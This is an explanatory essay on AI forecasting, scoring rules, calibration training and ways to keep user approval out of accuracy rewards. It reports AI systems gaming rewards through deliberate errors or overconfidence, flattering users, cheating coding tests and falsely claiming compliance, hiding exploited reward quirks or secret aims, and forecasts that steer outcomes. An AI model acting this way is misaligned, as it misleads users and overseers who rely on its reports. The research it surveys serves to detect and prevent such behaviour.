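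In *Are prediction markets good for anything* (Asterisk, 2026), Schwarz looked for users of public prediction markets. The most concrete beneficiaries he could name were energy traders and shipping companies, which could use forecasts about that year's Iran war, but he gave no figures for how many did. For markets on policy, economic news and leaders' promises, he found accurate prices but no evidence that anyone was acting on them. The forecasting site Metaculus, where he used to work, has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years with little effect on institutions.

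Schwarz expects that readers would prefer an answer from Claude to a price on the prediction market Polymarket, even if Claude's answer were less accurate. He has an interest in the comparison because he now runs a company that provides AI forecasts. A chatbot can explain its reasoning, take follow-up questions and help decide what to do. A deployer could therefore choose the less accurate system for these features, even if it had no objection to unwelcome answers.

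### What developers promise

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules instructing their models to tell people unwelcome truths. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used in training, asks Claude to express calibrated uncertainty even when the evidence conflicts with the position of an official body. Claude should not flatter people, and should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. It should also be as candid about Anthropic as about anyone else. Businesses that build products on Claude may tell it to avoid a subject but may not use it to deceive users against their interests, so they can more easily get it to omit an awkward fact than to state a falsehood.

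OpenAI's Model Spec likewise tells models not to flatter users or change their position merely to agree. It bars them from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own, and discourages them from fostering emotional reliance. It also says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, a rule that is unusually easy to test.

OpenAI had already published its rule against sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update. Botas and colleagues found that even Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, deferred to users on tasks that took the users' claims for granted.

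Those tests measured deference to users. Researchers could measure deference to deployers by asking a model the same factual questions under system prompts from companies that would welcome the true answer and from companies that would dislike it, then comparing its accuracy. For instance, a drug maker's chatbot should report the same rate of side effects for the company's drug as a rival's chatbot does.

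## Scoring rules that pay for calibrated forecasts

Users, managers and companies can push a forecaster to report something other than its honest probability if its reward depends on how they react. A proper scoring rule instead calculates the reward only from the reported probability and whether the event happened.

### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability *p* and reports *r*. The Brier penalty is (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

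*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*pr* + *p*.

Since (*r* − *p*)² is *r*² − 2*pr* + *p*², this equals

(*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The report affects only the squared gap, which is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise. The honest report therefore has a lower expected penalty than any other report.

If a chatbot estimates that the founder's restaurant has a 30% chance of lasting five years, its expected penalty for reporting 30% is 0.21. The expected penalty rises to 0.30 if it reports 60% to please her or 0% to sound decisive.

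The remaining part, *p*(1 − *p*), reflects how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for a toss-up and 0.0475 for an event with a 95% chance, no matter how good the forecaster is.

The proof shows that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, even if their beliefs are wrong. Beliefs closer to the truth earn better scores, so the rule also rewards research.

### One confident error

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value is

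−*p* ln *r* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*),

whose slope is zero only when *r* equals *p*, so this rule is proper too. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats someone who was nearly certain and wrong.

| Probability given to an event that didn't happen | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
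| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

The logarithmic score is better than the Brier score at discouraging inaccurate forecasts of rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, forecasting 0.1% instead of 1% raises the expected Brier penalty by less than 1%, but the expected logarithmic penalty by 25%.

An infinite penalty causes problems in training, so developers usually set a floor on the probabilities. With a floor of 1%, a model gets the same score for reporting 0.1% as for reporting 1%, so it has no reason to distinguish them. The floored version is therefore no longer exactly proper, as noted in *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents.

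### Training a model to state its confidence

A confidence threshold in each question tells a model when to abstain. A scoring rule can instead make the model report its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) use such a rule in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, then gives an answer and a confidence level. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on its confidence. At 80% confidence, it gets 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong.

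A model might seem able to cheat by giving an answer it knows is wrong and declaring zero confidence, which avoids any Brier penalty. But a model that answers with a chance *p* of being right, and says so honestly, expects

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

An answer with a 50% chance of being right therefore scores 0.25 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer scores 0. The best strategy is to give the most likely answer and report one's true confidence in it.

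Whether a deliberate mistake scores better depends on the scoring rule and its weight. With the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, the 50% answer earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, so the deliberate mistake becomes the better choice. Doubling the weight on the Brier penalty has the same effect for an answer with a 30% chance of being right, which then earns −0.12. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a wider family of combined rewards and finds this kind of "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets.

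Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so low confidence was often justified. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right.

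| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong model was wrong 37% of the time, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, as one would expect if it always claimed to be 100% sure. Adding the Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point.

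However, much of that improvement could come from the model learning only its overall accuracy. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always gave 62% as its confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.235, and the trained model scored 0.21. The trained model had therefore learned to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones, but only moderately well.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) separates answering a question from stating confidence in the answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct first answers a trivia question. The researchers then freeze the answer, so the model can't gain by changing it, and train only the model's confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, on a logarithmic score with a floor. Before training, the model got 63% of the questions right with a calibration error of 0.35. The researchers report substantially better calibration afterwards,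 including on kinds of question it had not trained on. Asking an untrained model the same question repeatedly and checking how often its answers agreed reduced the error to 0.11, so some of the benefit is available without training.

### Training on real events

The same method works for forecasts, with real outcomes as the correct answers. A developer collects questions that were settled after the model's training text ends, so the text doesn't contain the results. For each question, the developer gives the model only information from before a cutoff date, and the model writes several forecasts. A program scores them against the outcome, and the training algorithm makes the ones that scored above average more likely.

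Suppose a model's four attempts at a question are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the true chance is 40%.

| Forecast | Score relative to the group if the event happens | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.02 |
| 40% | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| 60% | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| 80% | +0.26 | −0.34 | −0.10 |

The correct forecast never comes top on a single question, but it has the best average, so training favours it over many similar questions.

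Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters this way. They used 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, along with news headlines published before each forecast, and later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. On 1,265 later questions, the best version, which combined seven forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the model before this training, and a calibration error of 0.062, compared with 0.089. The market price did better on both measures, at 0.151 and 0.043.

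The model nevertheless made $52, about 4 cents a bet, in a simulation where it bet one share on each question. A forecaster can be less accurate than the price overall and still make money, because it only needs to bet on the right side of the price often enough. But the simulation assumed the model could always trade within a cent of the last quoted price, and Kaunitz and colleagues found that good prices often vanish before anyone can use them.

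Mantic, an AI forecasting company, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, as described in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. On Mantic's scale, always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Gemini 3 Pro. The gain was only 3 points when the model worked without Mantic's research and forecasting tools. Mantic also found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the logarithmic score, possibly because Brier penalties can't exceed 1.

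In both cases, the developers gathered the information before training began. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let the model search the web during training, so the reward also shaped how it did research. After 2,113 questions, its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it made fewer searches. The paper's headline result is that this small model beat Claude Opus 4.5, which has since been superseded, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better). But always saying 50% would have scored 0.250. The test was hard because it left out questions with market prices near 0% or 100%, but the market price still scored 0.189. Training therefore improved the model's calibration but did not make its forecasts useful on these questions.

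### AI forecasters in late 2026

By July 2026, the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, on a benchmark called ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from Cassi AI first and found entries from xAI and Google DeepMind also at parity. The institute warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that comparing them with newer AI forecasts required statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems were competing against people who had stopped taking part two years earlier. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services.

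Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and most entrants see the market price in the question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that an entrant who submitted that price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always forecasting 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. But of the 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for multiple tests. The benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, so nearly all their apparent skill came from the market price, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

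Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares AI and people on the same questions at the same time, and hides the human forecasts from the AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, gives the latest comparison. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which luck could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

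AI systems have also done well in open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, though a year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

Live markets are a harder test, because a forecaster must improve on a price that already includes other people's knowledge. *Prediction Arena* (2026) had AI models trade real money on Kalshi and Polymarket early in the year. Their results differed greatly between the two platforms, and the study couldn't fully separate the effect of skill at choosing markets from that of more favourable prices. One model won 71.4% of its settled Polymarket bets, but that rate means little without the odds, and the model made only 18 trades.

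The best AI systems are therefore about as accurate as expert human forecasters, but there is no good evidence that they reliably beat a busy market.

### Contests with one winner

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty if forecasters want the best average score. A prize for first place changes what they want.

Suppose 100 people enter a contest with 20 questions, each about an event that everyone knows has a 70% chance of happening. If they all report 70%, they tie and each has a 1% chance of the prize. Now suppose one entrant reports 100% every time. This raises her expected total penalty from 4.2 to 6, but she beats everyone else if at least 18 of the 20 events happen. The chance of that is about 3.5%, so exaggerating more than triples her chance of winning. The higher expected penalty doesn't matter to her, because an entrant who finishes last gets the same as one who finishes second.

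AI training can create the same incentive by accident. Turtel and colleagues first used a common algorithm that divides each attempt's relative score by the standard deviation of its group. If an event has a 90% chance of happening and two attempts forecast 90% and 100%, the 100% forecast scores 0.01 better when the event happens and 0.19 worse when it doesn't, so the honest forecast scores better on average. But after the division, the better attempt always gets +1 and the worse one −1, so the 100% forecast scores better on average because it wins nine times out of ten. Under this algorithm, 39% of the model's forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%. When the researchers removed the division, the share fell to 8%, although the model sometimes produced gibberish and needed further safeguards.

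The simplest repair is to pay every forecaster according to their own score. If there must be a single prize, the computer scientist Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed holding a lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With two entrants, each one's chance in a lottery is

½ + ½ × (rival's Brier penalty − own Brier penalty).

An entrant's chance of winning each lottery falls linearly as their own penalty rises, so an honest report gives the best odds. But the lotteries also add luck. If one entrant averages a penalty of 0.15 and the other 0.20, the better one wins each lottery only 52.5% of the time and takes the prize after 100 questions about 69% of the time. The guarantee that honesty is the best strategy also assumes that the questions are unrelated.

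A developer that trains hundreds of models and keeps the top scorer on a leaderboard is also running a contest, even if none of the models is trying to win. Some overconfident models will score well by luck, so the developer should test its choice again on new questions.

### Forecasters who choose their questions

Someone who forecasts only near-certainties can get an excellent Brier score without special knowledge. On events with a 95% chance, an honest forecaster averages 0.0475. An equally good forecaster who forecasts toss-ups averages 0.25 and looks much worse.

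Comparing two forecasters only on questions both answered removes most of this advantage. Metaculus uses a peer score, which measures how much better a forecast was than others on the same question. It ranks entrants by total score rather than average, so that nobody can come first by answering a few questions and stopping. In the Metaculus tournament of spring 2026, one bot's average score would have placed it in the top five, but it answered only 51 of the 297 questions and finished 41st.

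When bots are ranked by total score, a mediocre bot that answers every question can finish above a better one that answers half. Entrants can also still look for questions on which their rivals are weak.

ForecastBench requires entrants to answer 95% of the questions and records a forecast of 50% for any they leave unanswered. To adjust for difficulty, it also subtracts the market price's Brier penalty from the entrant's on each question. Dominus found that this correction is imperfect, because the average entrant trails the market by less on questions that are hard for the market. The effect barely changed the superforecasters' result, but it could inflate the score of someone who picked such questions on purpose.

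In training, a model can also choose not to answer. If a missing forecast counted as 50%, the model could avoid the risk of a larger penalty by not answering. Afifi and colleagues penalized missing forecasts more than forecasts of 50%, and the share of questions the model answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%. Turtel and colleagues gave missing forecasts the maximum penalty. Neither rule could work for a chatbot that sometimes has good reason to decline, such as when a question is too vague to settle.

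### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof of honesty treats the event's probability as fixed, but people may act on a forecast and change that probability. Suppose a bank asks an AI system about the founder's restaurant before deciding on a loan. If the system reports 30%, the bank lends, and the restaurant has a 30% chance of lasting five years. If it reports 5%, the bank refuses, and without the loan the chance is 5%.

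Either report would be accurate, but the expected Brier penalty is 0.21 for the first and 0.0475 for the second, because the outcome is easier to predict after the second. Once *p* depends on *r*, the forecaster can influence the *p*(1 − *p*) part of the formula, so training a system on the score rewards it for making the business fail. Checking its calibration wouldn't reveal this, since about 5% of the restaurants it rated at 5% would survive.

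One fix is to keep a random sample of forecasts secret until the events are over and score only those. A system that can't tell which forecasts are secret does best by reporting the probability that would apply if nobody saw its answer. But nobody can use the secret forecasts, and a system that learned to recognise them could report honestly on those and still manipulate people with the rest. The bank also gets the answer to a slightly different question: how the restaurant would do if the bank decided without the forecast.

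The bank could instead ask for two forecasts, one with the loan and one without. Only one can be scored, because the bank either lends or doesn't. If the bank always follows the forecasts, the system can avoid being scored on an inaccurate one by steering the bank toward the other option. To give the system a reason to report both forecasts honestly, the bank would occasionally have to ignore them and decide at random. This is expensive with loans and indefensible with, for example, medical treatment.

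### Outcomes that arrive late and by luck

The founder's question takes five years to settle, by which time the model that answered it will be obsolete. Even a few weeks is too slow for most training, according to *OpenForecaster*. It instead uses past events that happened after the model's knowledge ends. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also uses such events, and restricts the model at each date to information available by then.

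The main danger when scoring forecasts of past events is that the model may find the outcome online. A web page with an old date may mention a later result, and a model that finds it will seem better at forecasting than it is. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed material dated after the cutoff, and used another model to look for indirect clues to the outcome. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by training on questions that are still open and rewarding the model once the outcomes are known, which limits it to questions that settle soon.

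The choice of questions can also leak information. A question such as "Will the minister resign by December?" can settle early only if the answer is yes. If a developer collected settled questions in June, the set would include ministers who had resigned but none who were still in office, and a model trained on it would overestimate the chance of resignation. Turtel and colleagues guarded against this in their test by using only questions whose original closing dates had passed when they compiled it.

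Even an outcome that arrives quickly gives noisy feedback, because it shows what happened and not how likely it was. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) tested the effect of this noise using school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model trained on the real answers. Another trained on answers randomly replaced with 0 or 100, using the real answer as the percentage chance of 100, so an answer of 30 became 100 in 30% of cases. In one run, the second model learned nearly as well as the first, but in another, with different random draws, it did little better than a model that had received no useful feedback.

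More questions average out the noise, but developers can't just reuse the ones they have. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, warning that a model trained on the same questions again would memorise the results instead of learning to forecast. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) adds that rewarding a model on single outcomes can teach it to rationalise what happened.

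### Hanson's market scoring rule

Scoring rules usually pay each forecaster separately, so a sponsor who asks ten people pays ten times for much the same information. The economist Robin Hanson designed a rule that pays only for improvements. There is one public forecast, which anyone can change. When the event is settled, each person who changed it receives

*b* × ln(new probability / old probability),

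using the probabilities of whatever actually happened. If the result is negative, the person pays. The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets the size of the stakes.

Suppose *b* is 100 and the forecast starts at 50%. Ana thinks the chance is 80% and moves the forecast there. If the event happens, she receives 100 × ln(0.8/0.5), or 47, and if it doesn't, she pays 91.6. If she is right about the 80%, she expects to gain about 19. Ben then moves the forecast to 90%. He receives 11.8 if the event happens and pays 69.3 if it doesn't. Someone who only copies the current forecast receives nothing, because they haven't changed it.

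If the event happens, the sponsor pays Ana and Ben 58.8 in total, which is 100 × ln(0.9/0.5). The 80% drops out because Ana's payment ends where Ben's begins. However many people take part, the sponsor's bill therefore depends only on the first and last forecasts. If there are *n* possible outcomes and each starts at 1/*n*, the worst case is a final forecast of 100% for the right one, which costs

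*b* × ln(1 / (1/*n*)) = *b* ln *n*.

For two outcomes and *b* = 100, that is about 69.

An automated market maker can use the same rule to sell shares that pay 1 if the event happens. Ana would buy 138.6 shares for a total of 91.6, and the price would rise from 0.50 to 0.80 as she bought. If the event happens, her profit is 47, the same as before.

A sharp bookmaker also pays for information when it takes accurate customers' bets, but it expects to earn the money back from its other customers. Hanson's sponsor treats the loss as the price of a good forecast. This arrangement suits questions that matter to a company or government but would never attract casual bettors.

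The sponsor has to guess what the information is worth. Ana wouldn't do research costing 30 for an expected gain of 19, and raising *b* enough to cover her costs would also raise the sponsor's maximum loss. The rule is also proper only for someone who acts once. If Ana can return, she might first move the forecast the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then correct it at a larger profit, like the bluffing bettor in Birge and colleagues' model. An AI developer that let several models take turns would have to watch for this manipulation, particularly if some of the models were copies that could cooperate.

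### A closing line for AI training

Bookmakers judge a bet by the closing line instead of waiting for the result. A developer could similarly train a model to predict a later consensus, such as the market price a week after the forecast.

If the market is unbiased, the average of all the prices it might show next week is the event's true probability, *p*. A model that reports *r* and pays a penalty equal to its squared distance from next week's price then expects

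(*r* − *p*)² + the variance of that price.

The honest report is again best, and there is much less noise. The outcome of a toss-up has a variance of 0.25. If the price typically moves by 5 percentage points in the week, its variance is 0.0025. Detecting a model that forecasts 60% when the chance is 50% takes about 400 forecasts if they are scored against outcomes, but about four if they are scored against prices.

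*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using later prices for questions that are still open, but only when the price has moved a lot and is close to 0% or 100%. This restriction selects the clearest signals, but it could introduce the same bias as collecting only the resignations.

Levy went further and used the current price, which requires no waiting. He trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions, and its forecasts were closer to market prices than those of the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This shows that the model learned to imitate the market, but not whether it predicted events better, because Levy used market prices both to train and to evaluate it.

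The survey describes the choice between outcomes and prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. Prices are less noisy than outcomes, but they may be wrong in the same direction every time, while outcomes are right on average. If traders overrate a popular candidate by 5 points, a model trained on their prices will learn to overrate the candidate too, and more data won't correct the error.

A system could also score well without forecasting anything, most easily by copying today's price, which is normally the best guess at next week's. Afifi and colleagues hid prices from their model because every model they tested drifted towards the market's forecast when it could see it. A developer can subtract the score that today's price would have earned to see whether a model improves on that price. This takes the same amount off the score for every possible report, so it doesn't reduce the incentive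 to copy for a model with no other information.

A more troubling method is to move the consensus. Suppose traders read the system's forecasts and shift the price halfway towards them. If the system's forecast is 20 points too high, the later price will be 10 points too high, and the squared error will be only a quarter of what it should be. In the drift model, this is equivalent to quadrupling the approval weight. The system that reported 60% to a hopeful user when its honest estimate was 50% would report 70%. The same could happen without traders if the consensus came from other AI systems that had learned from this one.

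*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* also considers using the model's own later forecast as the label where no market exists, on the grounds that the model will know more by then. This label is the easiest to game, because a model that forecasts 50% both today and next week gets a perfect score. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the later forecast on real outcomes, or take it from a separate model that is never shown the first one's forecasts.

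A developer could check the consensus, as bookmakers check the closing line, by settling a random sample of questions on outcomes alone and using later prices for the rest. But a modest bias takes many outcomes to detect. If the consensus were 5 percentage points too high on questions near 50%, detecting the error would take about 400 settled questions, and those questions would have to resemble the ones people ask.

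## Keeping approval out of the reward for accuracy

The Brier score stops being a proper scoring rule as soon as a developer adds a bonus for pleasing the user. Suppose a firm asks its AI system how likely a product is to launch on time. The system's honest estimate is 30%, but the manager in charge believes 80%. With an approval weight of 0.5, the report that earns the most reward is

(0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 ≈ 47%.

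The firm is deciding whether to book an advertising campaign for the launch date. Compared with waiting, the campaign gains $400,000 if the launch is on time and loses $300,000 if it is late, so it is worth booking only if the chance of an on-time launch is above 3/7, or about 43%. The firm sees an estimate of 47% and books the campaign. If the true chance is 30%, it loses an average of $90,000 by booking.

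Any approval weight above about 0.35 leads to the same mistake. At a weight of 0.1, the system would report 34.5% and the firm would wait. So a design that reduces approval's influence without removing it could still save the money.

### Hiding the manager's opinion

The simplest precaution is to ask for the forecast before the system learns what the manager thinks, because even a bare opinion can have a large effect. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time, on average, after users merely stated them. The rate was almost the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. But a system that reads the firm's emails and project plans will probably find out what the manager expects anyway.

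The developer can also hide the conversation from the grader, who then can't reward a forecast for matching the manager's view. But graders have their own views. If they tend to think a launch has a 50% chance of being on time, the same approval weight produces a report of about 37%, whatever the manager believes. The report is still wrong, but the error no longer depends on who is asking, so it is easier to find by checking the system's calibration.

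### Training for the same answer

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt includes an opinion. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested it on five Google models. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer. Then they added a line in which the user favoured a wrong option, and trained the model to give its original answer. In another version, they trained the model so that its internal activity on the question with the opinion matched its activity without it.

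The table gives the share of test questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong answer.

| Model | Before | After matching answers | After matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by less than three points in every case. But the training answers need to be fresh. When the researchers reused answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

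*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto et al., 2026) found that models trained on fixed answers tend to memorise their wording. In the paper's method, the model reads a question along with the user's opinion and writes a new answer each time. A frozen copy that sees only the question then scores each word by how likely the copy would have been to write it. Across three open models, this cut the rate of choosing the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for training on fixed answers. The models would usually have made the same mistake without seeing the opinion, so most of the remaining 8.1% isn't sycophancy. The opinion accounted for only 1 to 3 percentage points.

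Training on fixed answers also lowered the scores of one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, by between 15 and 35 points on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. The newer method kept the model within about 7 points of its starting scores. This method needs more computing because the model has to write new answers at every step and the copy has to score them.

Consistency training can make an already sycophantic model more sycophantic. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to confirm users' arithmetic, using only examples in which the user was right, but the models learned to confirm wrong answers too. Several kinds of consistency training then reduced this sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. One kind, which matches internal activity, increased it by an average of 18.8 percentage points, because a sycophantic model supplies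 sycophantic examples for its own training. Llama models already trained to follow instructions were barely affected. Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce sycophancy by other means first and to test again after consistency training.

A system can also learn to ignore too much, as Irpan and colleagues acknowledge. The manager may know something about the launch. Suppose managers sound this confident about 60% of the projects that finish on time and 40% of those that don't. The manager's confidence should then multiply the odds of finishing on time by 1.5, which raises an honest forecast from 30% to 39%. A system trained to disregard opinions would stay at 30%. Shapira and colleagues note that people seldom know how informative a source is, so the right amount of deference depends on the system's role and on what is at stake.

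In *BASIL*'s tests, a belief moved models' probabilities further when the user held it than when a third party did. A developer may be able to remove the flattery while still letting the model use the belief as evidence, by training away only that difference. The model would have to give the same forecast whether the 80% is the reader's view or an absent manager's. In the launch example, both forecasts should be 39%, and the firm would still wait.

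### Ratings after the consequences

People give more accurate ratings once they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used ratings collected this way to train small Llama models as shopping assistants. A simulated customer talked to the assistant, chose a product, and found out whether it had the required feature before rating the conversation. Another language model invented the outcomes, so no real people had to live with bad purchases.

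The researchers then had 200 people use either this assistant or one trained on immediate ratings. Ratings ran from 1 to 5. The benefit score was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one cheaply.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
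| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Customers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants were almost equally popular at first, so a developer who saw only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The effect on sycophancy was much smaller on a separate benchmark, where the rate was 66.7% after training with hindsight, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 68.5% before either kind of training.

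The method needs a simulator, which may be wrong. Liang and colleagues point out that its errors don't reward the assistant for misleading people, provided the simulator never sees what the assistant said. But the assistant can still learn the errors. If half of all simulated launches were on time, a forecaster trained on them would drift towards giving every launch a 50% chance of being on time. The firm could wait for real launches instead, but then each rating would take months.

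Even a rating given after the real launch could distort the forecast. The manager may judge it simply by how close it came to what happened, counting a punctual launch as 100% and a late one as 0%. If the system reports *r*, the expected gap is

0.3(1 − *r*) + 0.7*r* = 0.3 + 0.4*r*,

which is smallest when *r* is zero. The system would learn to call an on-time launch impossible. This happens to give the right answer about the advertising, but it would mislead a colleague considering something that is worth doing at a 20% chance. The Brier score avoids the problem by squaring the gap, so the firm should use it for the forecast and save the manager's later rating for the accompanying advice, such as which delays to worry about.

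Hindsight ratings also don't reflect what would have happened otherwise. Shoppers who didn't buy anything learned nothing more before giving their second rating. If the manager postpones the launch because of the forecast, nobody finds out whether the original date was achievable.

### Rewarding confessions separately

AI systems often don't volunteer their faults. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), models worked on coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. Three of the models cheated in 264 episodes and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of them. Models vary a lot, though. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined what AI agents reported after breaking a rule. Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed to have complied in 12 of 20 cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of its 10.

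In December 2025, OpenAI published a method that lets a model admit a fault without being penalised for it. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) explain in *Split Personality Training* that the model writes a separate confession after its main answer, and the reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task. They add that the confessions rarely missed misbehaviour.

Grading confessions separately from forecasts can give an AI system a reason to admit that it slanted a forecast. Suppose a slanted forecast of 47% earns 10 points and the honest 30% earns 8. If a single grader scores both the forecast and the confession, and takes off 4 points for an admitted fault, the system gets 10 for slanting silently and 6 for slanting and admitting it, so it doesn't confess. If a separate grader gives 5 points for an honest confession and leaves the first score alone, slanting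 and admitting it earns 15.

But an honest forecast with nothing to confess earns only 13, so the system still scores higher by slanting. In the launch example, the manager would read 47% while the confession gave the real estimate as 30%. The confession helps only if someone other than the manager reads it before the firm books the advertising. The developer could instead deduct points for confessed slanting, but the system would then have a reason to deny it again. The grader would need a way to catch false denials, such as asking for the forecast again without mentioning the manager.

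Related experiments suggest that a little training in candour can make a model much more likely to admit a secret aim. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples of answering a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then saying truthfully whether the answer was right. They gave both the original and retrained models instructions to keep secret, such as to book only American Airlines flights even when these cost far more. When asked directly, the original model denied having a secret aim, while the retrained one nearly always admitted it. But the retrained model still pursued its secret aims about as successfully as before. Another drawback is that the training deliberately teaches the model to make some factual mistakes.

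A model may not be able to notice a habit of agreeing that it picked up in training, even if it can read a secret instruction. Dietz and colleagues tested something closer to a trained habit. They used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward, such as a preference for country populations in brackets, and to deny doing so. Dietz and colleagues added a small set of extra weights that switch on only after the model has answered, and trained them to review the answer honestly. Since these weights are off while the model writes its answer, they can't change what it tells the user.

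The reviewer flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a quirk and cleared 95.3% of the others. The same model without the extra weights never reported exploiting the quirk. Half of the test answers were bad, however. If only 1 answer in 100 were slanted, 10,000 answers would produce about 97 correct flags and 465 false ones, so somebody would have to check the flags before acting on them.

### Scoring the number and the tone apart

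A developer can let raters reward how a forecast is written while scoring its probability only against the outcome. The system writes its probability in a separate field, and a program computes the Brier score once the outcome is known. Raters compare replies for clarity and tone. The replies they compare must state the same probability, because a rater choosing between a reply that says 30% and one that says 47% could be rewarding the number.

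The text can still suggest a different probability from the number. A reply might give 30% and then dwell on how often determined teams beat expectations, which could leave the manager thinking the chance is much higher. To catch this, the developer could remove the number, ask another model what probability the remaining text suggests, and penalise any gap between its answer and the stated figure. This check would be fairly rough, like the judging behind the Pander Score.

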